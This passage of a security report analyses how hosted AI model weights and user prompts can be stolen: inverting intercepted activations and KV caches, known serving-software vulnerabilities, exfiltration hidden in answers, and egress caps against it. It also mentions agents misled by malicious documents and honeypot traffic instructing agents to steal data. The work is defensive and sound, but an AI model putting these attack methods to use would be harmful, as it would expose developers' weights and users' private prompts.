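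The server still has to pass the weights from its processor to its accelerators, and on an ordinary machine they cross that link unencrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a confidential mode in which the processor can leave encrypted data in a shared area of memory, and the accelerator fetches it and decrypts it internally. Encryption slows loading. Asad and Grunseid report 51.6 gigabytes per second into one accelerator without encryption and, in different tests, 3.5 to about 10 with it. At those speeds, 140 gigabytes of weights take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of three, but they then stay in the accelerator's memory, so they don't have to be sent again for each request.

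### Reading prompts from activations

Some internal messages effectively contain the prompt. Dynamo's cache announcements, for example, can include token numbers in their raw form, and anyone with the model's tokenizer (the table that assigns numbers to pieces of words) can turn those back into text. Dynamo's own version of the messages replaces the numbers with hashes, short fingerprints of each block of tokens. NVIDIA warns that these hashes still show when two prompts share a beginning, and that an attacker can guess predictable text, compute its hash and look for a match.

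The KV cache is less direct, since it consists of keys and values rather than tokens, but the model can interpret it. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known flaw to take over a vLLM server and made it reuse the first request's KV cache for every later request. They then sent two prompts at the same time, "Hello, I am Alice" and "Hello, I am Bob", and both users got a reply that greeted Alice. Shi and colleagues controlled the server, while an interceptor holds only a copy of the cache, but if he can load that copy into the same model, he can prompt the model to describe the conversation. If the service runs an open model, he can download the weights and do this on his own hardware.

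With the weights, he can also recover the exact text from other activations. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. He tries each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, runs the model up to the layer he intercepted, and keeps the token whose activations match. Then he does the same for the second position, and so on. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes at most about 100 million trials. If he had to guess all the tokens at once, the number of combinations would have about 5,000 digits.

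Thomas, Zahran and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *Hidden No More* (2025). They recovered prompts almost perfectly from the activations of several open models, and their attack still worked against various defences that shuffled the activations or added noise. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues gave a reason why such attacks can work in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). They proved that, with probability one, different prompts produce different activations, and they found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof treats activations as exact numbers, whereas real systems round them, but the comparisons suggest that rounding seldom gives two prompts the same activations.

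Without a closed model's weights, the interceptor can't use this method, but he may still be able to build a dictionary that matches stored values to tokens. In many current models, the values that the first layer stores for a token depend only on that token, because the layer hasn't yet mixed in anything from earlier tokens. He can open an ordinary account, send prompts that together contain every token in the vocabulary, and record the first-layer values as they cross the link. The vocabulary is about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. He can then use the dictionary to identify the tokens in other customers' caches. This follows from the architecture, but on a real service he would also have to pick out his own requests from the traffic and cope with any compression of the cache.

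Unencrypted activations are therefore best treated as if they were the prompts. The interceptor needs some technical skill, but he doesn't need to break any encryption, and he can read his recordings for as long as he keeps them.

### Working out weights from activations

In principle, activations can reveal weights too. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a secret matrix *W*, with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). An interceptor sees (1, 1) go in and (3, 3) come out, then (1, 2) go in and (4, 6) come out. The two inputs differ by (0, 1), so the difference between the outputs, (1, 3), is the second column of *W*. Subtracting it from the first output gives the first column, (2, 0), which completes the matrix.

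The same works at any size. For a square matrix of width *d*, the interceptor collects *d* inputs, none of which is a mixture of the others, and writes them side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*. The outputs form a matrix *Y*. Then

*Y* = *W* × *X*, and therefore *W* = *Y* × *X*⁻¹

where *X*⁻¹ is the inverse of *X*. Because he sees both sides, he gets the true entries of *W*. In the attack on logits he saw only the outputs, which left an unknown transformation.

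For *d* = 8,192, the inputs contain 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, or about 67 million. At two bytes each, they take up 134 megabytes, the same as *W*, and the outputs take up another 134. Each token supplies one input, so about 6,000 words of text could be enough. Real activations contain rounding errors and tend to resemble one another, so an attacker would need more text and would get only an approximation. Neither problem looks prohibitive for someone who can record a busy link for an hour.

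The thief's main obstacle is that real links seldom carry both the input and the output of a single matrix multiplication. In pipeline parallelism, an 80-layer model split evenly across eight servers sends activations over the network only after every tenth layer. Between two crossings, the activations pass through ten rounds of attention and many nonlinear steps, and no single matrix can describe the change. The equation above then has no solution that would help the thief.

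Tensor parallelism produces traffic within every layer, but it usually splits two successive weight matrices across accelerators as a pair, with a nonlinear step between them. Each accelerator keeps its intermediate values local and sends out only its share of the pair's final result. An interceptor can at best observe the pair's inputs and outputs. This would normally require access to the links between accelerators, and someone who controls the host has easier ways to get the weights.

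Each key or value in the KV cache is the product of a weight matrix and a hidden vector, but an interceptor sees only the product, because the hidden vector stays on the accelerator. The first layer is a partial exception, because an interceptor with an account knows which token he sent. He can record the first-layer value for each token, and the resulting table is in effect the product of the layer's value matrix and the model's table of token vectors (after the model has rescaled them). This gives him information about the weights, but as with the logits, countless pairs of matrices give the same product.

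Hasan and Vassilev's curvature attack on feed-forward networks needs inputs that differ very slightly, which a passive listener can't supply. An interceptor who can alter traffic might be able to run the attack by injecting his own activations into an unauthenticated link, if he can also read the results before further layers change them. At a width of 8,192, one set of measurements would take 134 million queries, or about 2.2 terabytes of input. An internal network can carry that much, but so many forged inputs would be hard to hide from the operator.

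An eavesdropper who records activations for long enough could instead train a replacement for each block of layers on that block's inputs and outputs. This is distillation with much more detailed data than text answers provide, but it still produces an imitation. Someone who wants the actual weights would do far better to tap the link that carries them when the model loads.

### Encrypting the links

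The narrow port keeps outsiders off all these links. A customer who can only send prompts can't connect to the KV cache service or request a file from storage. But internal traffic doesn't pass through the port, so the port doesn't limit what an attacker can read once he controls a switch or another machine on the same segment.

Other ways of separating machines have the same weakness. A vLLM note on government encryption rules states that "Network isolation alone is not cryptography". InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI data centres, for example, keeps customers apart with partitions. According to Oracle, every packet carries a 16-bit number that identifies its partition. The number controls where the packet may go, but it doesn't conceal the contents from someone who taps the cable.

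The direct remedy is to encrypt the links. Because RDMA bypasses the operating system, the network hardware has to do the encryption. Inavolu and Hasan use MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links, on network cards with their own processors. Their software lets an operator request a server with encrypted RDMA much like requesting one with a certain amount of memory, and the applications need no changes.

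However, MACsec protects only one cable at a time. Each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so operators have to trust every device on the path, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*. MACsec protects the data from a tap on the cable but not from a rogue switch. IPsec can protect data across several networks. Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for this traffic whose first version appeared in June 2025, has its own security layer, partly based on IPsec. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* predicts that Ultra Ethernet will coexist for some time with the older form of RDMA over Ethernet.

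Encryption between accelerators depends on the chip generation. For groups of eight Hopper accelerators, NVIDIA offered a protected mode that left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. The newer Blackwell chips have hardware for encrypting NVLink, according to an answer to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA now supports encrypted NVLink among up to eight Blackwell chips, and in *Confidential AI Solutions* it claims the same protection for all 72 accelerators in a Vera Rubin rack.

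The slowdown from encryption looks tolerable. On B200 accelerators, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption lowered the raw speed of NVLink by 11 to 18 percent. They reported a loss of 10 percent for operations in which several accelerators combine their results, but their measurements for the most common one, 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it, imply 16 percent. Small messages took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. A complete service slows down much less, because its accelerators spend only part of their time communicating.

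Combining encryption between accelerators with fast links between servers is harder. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on these chips blocks direct RDMA transfers to and from the accelerators. The KV cache then has to go through the host processors at both ends, over the same slow encrypted path that delays loading. They didn't measure how this affects a service that separates prefill from decode, which is the arrangement with the most internal traffic to protect.

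Some operators spread a model's work over several sites. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept the long-distance connections between sites, which may run over public infrastructure. *Cryptographic Protection*, a requirement written for SL5, calls for at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every connection between facilities. It also requires encryption on all links between accelerators inside a facility.

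Whatever protocol encrypts a link, the machines at both ends have to decrypt the data, so an attacker who has taken over one of them can read whatever it sends or receives. Shi and colleagues reduce this exposure by encrypting each user's data with a separate key, so most of the serving software handles only encrypted data. A small trusted program decrypts it just before the accelerator needs it. In their tests this lowered throughput by 4 to 10.7 percent, and the highest figure was for a version that also used confidential computing. Their system protects users' data but isn't designed to hide the weights. The SL5 requirement covers the accelerator's whole workload. Data must arrive encrypted, and the accelerator must cut off the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything.

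## How do attackers reach the server behind the port?

To steal a hosted model's weights, an attacker needs access to a machine that holds them. He may get it through the port itself. The server has to read whatever arrives there, and a flaw in the software that reads it can give him control of the machine. He may also find another connection that the operator left open by mistake, or look for a copy of the weights stored somewhere other than the inference server.

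### How segmentation works

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone contains the gateway and the machines staff use to log in. The computing zone contains the inference servers, and the storage zone contains the weight files and other data. Administrators use the management zone to configure all these machines and watch for intruders. If each zone has its own network, traffic between zones has to pass through a firewall, which allows some connections and drops the rest.

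The safest setting is to drop every connection that isn't on a list of allowed connections. Each entry specifies the machine that may open the connection, the machine it may reach, and a network port. The port is a number that identifies one program on the receiving machine. A small inference service might need only five entries.

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Inference server | Prompts in, answers out |
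| Inference server | Weight storage | Loading the encrypted weights |
| Inference server | Key service | Getting the key to decrypt them |
| Inference server | Other inference servers | Activations and KV cache |
| Management machine | Inference server | Updates, restarts, health checks |

Any other connection fails, including one from the gateway to storage or from an inference server to the internet.

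Separate networks make it harder for an intruder to work inwards. An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop with a phishing email has to get onto one of the machines in the table before they can reach the storage servers. On an undivided network, they could try every machine in the data centre directly from the laptop.

Denying unlisted connections blocks outside access to services that nobody meant to offer. For example, a firewall that admits only traffic to the port for prompts and answers would have kept outsiders from reaching vLLM's flawed KV cache transfer service. vLLM's documentation recommends this setting.

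The ban on outbound connections matters once an attack has begun. Firewalls usually stop outsiders from connecting to a server, so attackers often make the server connect to them and then send it commands over that connection, a technique called a reverse shell. The UAE Cyber Security Council, relaying an NVIDIA bulletin of August 2025, listed a flaw in NVIDIA's Triton server that allowed this through a crafted web request. With outbound connections blocked, the request could still trigger the flaw, but the server could not connect to the attacker.

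A basic firewall checks who is connecting but not what they send. Guo and Tomlinson warn that firewalls are often inadequate against insiders, stolen passwords and supply-chain tampering. They recommend "zero trust", in which every user, device and program must keep proving its identity, even inside the network. This would stop an intruder on the internal network from posing as the gateway, but it wouldn't stop one who had taken over the gateway.

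### Flaws in the software that reads requests

A prompt passes through several programs before the model processes it. One reads the web request, another puts the text into a template that marks which words came from the user, and a third converts the result into tokens. If the user attached an image or a video, a decoder unpacks it. Many decoders are written in languages such as C, which don't automatically check that data fits into the memory reserved for it. If a program reserves 1,000 bytes for an image and writes 1,200, the last 200 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker can sometimes construct a file that uses this overflow to run his own code on the machine.

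Triton, an open-source program for serving many kinds of model, had several flaws of this type. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), from the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one in which a request could make Triton write outside its reserved memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an attacker could combine it with other flaws, starting with a minor information leak, and potentially take over the server without logging in. Wiz's researchers found the problem and reported it to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*. The UAE notice lists another memory error, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that an attacker could trigger with a web request.

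vLLM had a memory error in decoding video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces the advisory of February 2026, which describes two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a server with a video model. The first revealed where the program kept data in memory, which operating systems normally randomise to make such attacks harder. The second was an overflow in a decoder from an outside library. A standard vLLM installation doesn't ask callers for a key, and the attack was feasible even on one that did. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user.

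LMDeploy, another open-source serving program, had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. LMDeploy accepted the web address of an image and fetched it without checking whether the address belonged to an internal machine. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), attackers could use this to reach internal networks and the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives rented machines information about themselves, often including temporary passwords. NVD's *CVE-2026-33626*, the US government's record, also classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting lmdeploy package* (2026) marks it as "Attacked", so someone has apparently used it.

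vLLM had the same kind of flaw. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* warns that any internal service without its own protection becomes a target, including other model servers. Such services often lack a login because their developers never expected outsiders to reach them. The advisory also argues against leaving the problem to the software that coordinates the cluster, because it can't easily distinguish vLLM's legitimate requests from those an attacker provoked. vLLM's remedy is a setting that limits downloads to domains the operator has listed.

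The most widespread of these flaws was in how servers that share a model handle internal messages, which they often exchange through the library ZMQ. Several projects unpacked these messages with Python's "pickle", which can run code contained in the data, and didn't check who sent them. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how the mistake spread as developers copied code from one project to another. The affected file in SGLang, a rival of vLLM, begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024, NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM in May 2025, and Modular fixed Max Server in June 2025. When Oligo published its account, Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

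Oligo lists vLLM as fixed in May 2025 because a newer engine without the flaw had become the default. But according to the project's own advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the developers decided not to repair the old engine because it was already off by default and the repair would have required extensive changes. They told anyone still using it across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network.

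Whether a narrow port would have helped depends on where the faulty code was. The table includes one more Triton flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025) locates it in the functions that control which models the server runs.

| Product | Class of flaw | Made public | Would a narrow port have stopped an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Triton | Memory errors triggered by requests | August 2025 | Not reliably, because the server still has to read requests |
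| NVIDIA Triton | Command injection in a management function | September 2025 | Yes |
| vLLM | Memory error in video decoding | February 2026 | Only if the port accepts nothing but text |
| LMDeploy | Request forgery in image loading | April 2026 | Only if the port accepts nothing but text; a ban on outbound connections would have limited the damage |
| Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, Max Server | Unsafe unpacking of internal messages | October 2024 to June 2025 | Yes, but not an intruder on the internal network |

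Accepting only text, as RAND's SL3 benchmark requires, would have removed two of these five problems. But many customers want to send images, and a developer who refuses images loses business. The developer can instead do the risky work on a machine that doesn't hold the weights. Anthropic's API server already handles the conversion into tokens this way, and a separate machine could also decode images. An attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious file would still need a second flaw to reach the weights.

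Servers need to check even purely numerical input. vLLM can accept embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts its input into, directly from the customer. According to its documentation, a compressed embedding of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes and exhaust the server's memory, so vLLM checks the declared size before unpacking it. Without that check, such a request could crash the server, but it wouldn't reveal the weights.

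### Connections left open by mistake

An operator who means to open only an inference port may unknowingly open others. Kroll, a security consultancy, examined the serving program TorchServe in 2024 and found that it started five network services: two for inference, two for management and one for performance figures. The management services could load a new model. Kroll compares loading a model from an outside source to running an unknown program, because model files can contain code. Instead of checking who was calling, TorchServe relied on accepting connections only from its own machine, but until version 0.11 one management service and one inference service also accepted connections from other machines. Version 0.11.1, released later in 2024, required callers to present a token by default.

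Kroll also explains why such services end up exposed. Accelerators are expensive, so a company puts the model on one special machine and its applications on others. The applications then can't reach a server that accepts only local connections, so a developer in a hurry may open it to all connections.

Even a firewall with a single open port may not be enough. vLLM can require a key from callers, but the key protects only some of the functions on its web server. The functions that need no key include one that pauses the service, one that replaces the model's weights and a second way to run the model. All the functions share one port, so a firewall that filters by port number can't block some and allow others. vLLM's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of the server to forward only requests for approved functions. They also warn operators never to turn on development mode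 in production, because it lets callers run arbitrary procedures inside the engine.

Other projects also leave it to the operator to secure the server. According to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, its model server neither encrypts traffic nor restricts access on its main interfaces, although operators can set a key for the functions that generate text. The developers recommend adding the missing protection with a reverse proxy or load balancer. This approach is reasonable as long as the operator does so.

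Oligo found thousands of ZMQ services communicating unencrypted over the public internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes how this can happen with vLLM. When a model runs on several machines, the main one opens a service on all its network connections to broadcast data to the others. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone who connects receives the same data.

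Attackers look for such openings. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most were attempts to find model interfaces, test stolen keys or locate exposed configuration files. One group's requests contained instructions for an AI agent to scan for victims, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The attackers wanted to use someone else's model at the owner's expense. Symantec didn't report any attempt to take weights, but someone looking for weights could find the same machines with the same scanner.

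Servers also have a management connection that works even when the operating system is off. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the server's main board with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the machine, update its built-in software and control how it starts. Researchers have found flaws in these controllers that give full remote access and a way into the server itself. An attacker who takes over a baseboard management controller is close to being what this report calls a host controller, without ever touching the inference port. The management network therefore needs at least as much protection as the inference port.

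### Routes that avoid the port

The inference server rarely holds the only copy of the weights. The training system saves checkpoints, the storage zone keeps the finished file, and each additional data centre needs its own copy. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes regular backups, which protect the developer from losing the file but also give a thief another copy to steal. The same list calls for encryption, isolated storage, a ban on keeping weights on local devices, and a central inventory of models in production, which helps the security team keep track of the copies it has to guard.

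Attackers can also use staff accounts. If an administrator is allowed to copy the weights to a new data centre, a thief with that administrator's password and access to his machine may be able to copy them too. The firewall lets the connection through because both the connection and the machine are permitted. Requiring several people to approve each copy, as RAND does at SL3, makes a single stolen account less useful.

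An attacker can be inside the server from the start if a supplier's software or hardware has been compromised. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022, somebody planted a malicious package called "torchtriton" (unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton server) among the components that PyTorch installs. Code from such a package runs on the developer's machines with the same access as the legitimate software, and may be able to read the weights without exploiting any flaw in the port. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of tampered servers, accelerators and network equipment, since manufacturers around the world supply these parts and demand is high enough to rush production.

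An insider may not need to break in. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders, along with employees and contractors, because agents act on their own inside the network. An agent that maintains the serving software may have the same permissions as the engineer it works for. An attacker who misleads the agent with a malicious document can use those permissions without stealing a password.

In a shared data centre, other customers can also be a threat. A flaw in the hypervisor can let one customer's virtual machine reach another's memory. Guo and Tomlinson add that if an accelerator doesn't clear its memory after a job, the next customer may find remnants there. Those remnants could include weights. A developer who doesn't share machines avoids both problems.

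### How weights have leaked so far

In both of RAND's examples of leaked models, the leak began with copies the developer had given to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files for public download, as The Verge reported that March in an article RAND cites. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

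Neither leak went through an inference port. The best-documented case of weight extraction through a port is a 2024 experiment in which Carlini and colleagues took one layer from each of two small OpenAI models. Attackers have copied models' behaviour through the port on a much larger scale. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six China-based AI companies of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

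Two leaks are weak evidence about the risk to models that a developer never shares. They became public because somebody posted the files, whereas an intelligence service that copied weights would have good reason to keep quiet. The victim might not notice the theft, or might prefer not to disclose it. The two cases do show that weights can leak without a technical attack on a server.

### How much closing one route helps

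The flaws of 2025 and 2026 support RAND's case for exposing as little as possible to attack. Several were in functions that an inference service doesn't need to offer to the public. If an operator had removed those functions, outsiders couldn't have exploited the flaws, even before anyone reported them. That is much safer than waiting for a fix, which took 81 days in the Triton case.

But RAND also warns that securing one route doesn't make up for leaving another open. Its 2024 report lists 38 kinds of attack, most with evidence of use against real systems, and many don't involve the inference interface. As an invented example, suppose a thief has five independent routes to the weights, each with a 10 percent chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the developer closes one route, the chance falls only to 34 percent. If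 one route is much weaker than the others, closing it helps far more, but strengthening any other does very little. Real routes aren't independent, since a stolen administrator's account may open several at once.

The inference port deserves early attention because anyone with an account can use it. Most other routes require a stolen password, a willing insider or a compromised supplier, all of which criminals and intelligence services can obtain. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report, cites two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at RAND's SL3 or slightly below. That leaves both companies exposed to espionage by the most capable states, even though they already serve their models through restricted interfaces. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more in defending against such states, while OpenAI said it has many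 layers of protection.

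## How long would a compromised server need to send the weights out?

Suppose an attacker has taken over the inference server and can read the weights in its memory. The firewall blocks every outbound connection except the one through the inference port, so the attacker has to send the weights out that way, disguised as answers. Brown and colleagues assume a model comparable to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. Without a limit on volume, sending that much data over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take 48 minutes.

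Answers to customers need far less capacity. A page of 500 English words takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the weights are as large as 1.2 billion pages of text. A developer can use this difference by setting an egress cap, which limits how much data can leave the server in a given time. If the cap leaves room for little besides the answers, the thief needs much longer to send the weights out, and the security team has more time to notice.

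### The case for an egress cap

A cap on outbound data works however the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data centre that lets out only 10 gigabytes, so nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network. A cap does little to protect emails or source code, which are small enough to slip out with ordinary traffic, but it suits weights, which are much larger.

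Two 2024 publications applied output limits to AI. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an output cap for staff who run their own code on the weights. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the output of the whole inference service, an idea he didn't claim to have invented. He hoped the cap could be low enough to stop an attacker in full control of the servers from getting the weights out, but high enough that customers wouldn't notice it.

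Greenblatt argued that a company spending vastly more of its computing budget on running its best model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one. So he expected the tokens a model handles in service to outnumber its training tokens by at most a factor of ten or a hundred, and perhaps not at all. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens of text per weight. Most of the tokens handled in service are prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre. He concluded that the number of tokens a top model generates might be close to its number of weights. That holds at the lower end of his range, but a factor of a hundred would mean 2,000 tokens handled per weight. He also warned that the argument fails for smaller models, which developers train to be cheap and then run at enormous volume.

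Greenblatt illustrated the argument with a then-hypothetical GPT-6. He supposed that its weights would take 100 terabytes after compression and that it would write a short book for every person on Earth, 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the books would come to 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights.

Both assumptions look optimistic. The largest models of 2025, with up to a few trillion weights, took up several terabytes, not 100. If the weights took up 4 terabytes, the same 10 terabytes of traffic could carry them two and a half times. To reach 0.1 bits per token, Greenblatt wanted to compress the answers with a weaker model, one whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inference server and the gateway would each have a copy, and the server would send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, so predictable words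 would add almost no data. His colleague Fabien Roger tried this with small open models and got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the same text would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights were assumed to.

Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that upload caps can cheaply force a thief to break into the building. He gave about 60 percent to the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence. He said he was not a security expert, and no specialist had reviewed the post.

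The cap also has to sit on a device that the attacker doesn't control, since a compromised server could ignore its own limit. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a rate cap that depends on the size of the model.

### What developers have adopted

Anthropic introduced caps in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It announced more than 100 security controls and singled out "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as specific to protecting weights. These limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic's security systems can also block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even from systems he has largely taken over, which implies that the 2025 limits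 were not yet that low.

In the longer report on ASL-3, Anthropic calls its limits on outbound bandwidth experimental. Setting them forced the company to find out how data leaves its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect intrusions. The report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as unfinished work. Exceptions especially weaken bandwidth limits, because a single fast connection that escapes them is enough to send out all the weights. ASL-3 also isn't meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

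Anthropic published no figure for the cap. The public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits details about current protections if those details could help attackers, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic has lowered its limits. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was restricting network access and strengthening encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models. Restricting network access limits where data can go but doesn't by itself limit how much leaves over a permitted connection.

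### A formula for the time

Brown and colleagues estimate how long the theft would take if outgoing traffic were capped. They assume the developer sizes the connection for customers' normal traffic and checks that everything leaving the server has the expected format. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collects them through accounts he has created or hijacked. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends requiring every message leaving the server to match an incoming request, which would help enforce these restrictions. The server then couldn't start a transfer by itself, so someone outside would have to keep sending prompts.

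The formula is

days = (model size × compression ratio) / (output per user per day × attacker's accounts × usable fraction)

The compression ratio is the share of the original size that remains, so 1/32 means the thief has made the file 32 times smaller. Brown and colleagues chose these values:

- The model has 2.88 × 10¹³ bits.
- Each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits.
- The attacker has 200,000 accounts. This is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and they think a larger share would easily attract suspicion.
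- He can use a tenth of the output. Published methods hide up to 5 bits in a word, and a five-letter word takes up 40.

The accounts together carry 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion stolen bits a day. At that rate, sending the full weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1 percent chance each day that the developer notices. The thief must go undetected every day of the transfer, so his chance of success is 0.999 raised to the number of days. The table shows the arithmetic with their inputs for four kinds of daily use.

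| Output per account per day | Days, full weights | Days, compressed 32-fold | Chance of success, full weights | Chance of success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 | 3.7 | 89% | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 | 0.2 | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 0.16 | 0.005 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

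A cap on the outgoing data rate that is set for a text service is a serious obstacle, at least to a thief who can't compress the weights much. A service that also sends voice or video needs a cap so high that it hardly slows the thief down.

The chance of detection is the least certain input. At 0.1 percent a day, a developer would take nearly three years on average to notice the intruder. At 1 percent a day, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 83 to 15 percent in the compressed text case, but would still be 96 percent with images. Brown and colleagues assume that the chance of detection stays the same however much the attacker sends, though they concede that more activity might expose the attacker sooner. They also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the compromised server, which the developer might notice.

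The cap accounts for less of the 6,000-day estimate than it seems to. With 100 million users receiving 30 kilobytes each, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would finish in 1.2 days. The estimate is 5,000 times longer because it assumes that the attacker controls only one account in 500 and can use only a tenth of the data those accounts receive. Much of the protection therefore depends on the developer recognising fake customers and limiting how much data an answer can hide. Checking answers for hidden data is a separate defence from the cap.

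If the attacker has also taken over the gateway, he doesn't need the accounts. The server could hide data in its answers to all users, and the gateway could collect it. By the same calculation, the full weights would reach the gateway in 12 days, or in about nine hours at 32-fold compression. He would still have to send them on, but the gateway is connected to the internet and may have no cap of its own.

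One reader of Greenblatt's post similarly objected that an attacker could spread the leak thinly over many conversations. If each of a billion monthly sessions carried 128 bytes, a 0.64-terabyte model would leak in five months. Greenblatt replied that a top model's total output is probably comparable in size to its weights, so the attacker would have to use a large share of that output.

Caps also don't protect short secrets. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weight file from a backup, or recorded it on its way to the server, needs only the decryption key. A compromised server that has loaded the weights may still have the key in memory, and since the key is typically 32 bytes long, it would fit in a single answer. An attacker can also use the hacked server to run the model without monitoring, without stealing the weights. Greenblatt considers this less harmful than theft, but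 still a huge problem.

### What agents do to the estimate

Brown and colleagues describe ten pages a day as roughly in line with average use in 2024, but that is probably too high. They cite a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who put the company's output in February 2024 at about 100 billion words a day. Divided among 100 million users, that is 1,000 words each, or two pages.

Software agents generate far more text. At 50 tokens a second, an agent produces a million tokens in five and a half hours. An illustrative figure for a heavy account in 2026 is a million tokens a day, which is about 750,000 words, or 36 million bits. That is 150 times the text in the original estimate. With 200,000 such accounts, sending the full weights would take 40 days instead of 6,000, and sending the compressed weights would take little more than one day.

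An attacker is unlikely to run that many agents and doesn't need to. About 1,330 accounts at this volume receive as much text as 200,000 accounts at ten pages a day. Opening or hijacking 1,330 accounts is much easier than doing so with 200,000, and heavy use no longer stands out when many real customers run agents all day. This weakens the assumption that an attacker needs a huge network of fake users.

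An attacker needs the same amount of text however fast he collects it. If a tenth of the output is usable, the full weights require about 8 trillion tokens of answers, and the compressed weights 250 billion. At RAND's ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost up to $40 million for the full weights and $1.25 million for the compressed ones. An intelligence service could afford either sum. A criminal group might have to rely on stolen accounts, whose owners would see the bills.

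The developer can reduce how much of an agent's text leaves the server. Greenblatt suggests keeping hidden reasoning and discarded drafts inside the data centre, with another model to monitor them. This lets the developer set a lower cap without removing anything the customer would have read.

### How much can a thief compress the weights?

Developers often run models compressed to half or a quarter of their original size. They stop there because the model still has to answer quickly and well. A thief can compress further, because he can repair the model afterwards with extra training. Brown and colleagues claim that this allows 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal loss.

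The claim was tested on two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects on which guessing gets about 25 percent of answers right. All the compressed models had been through the repair training.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
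| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

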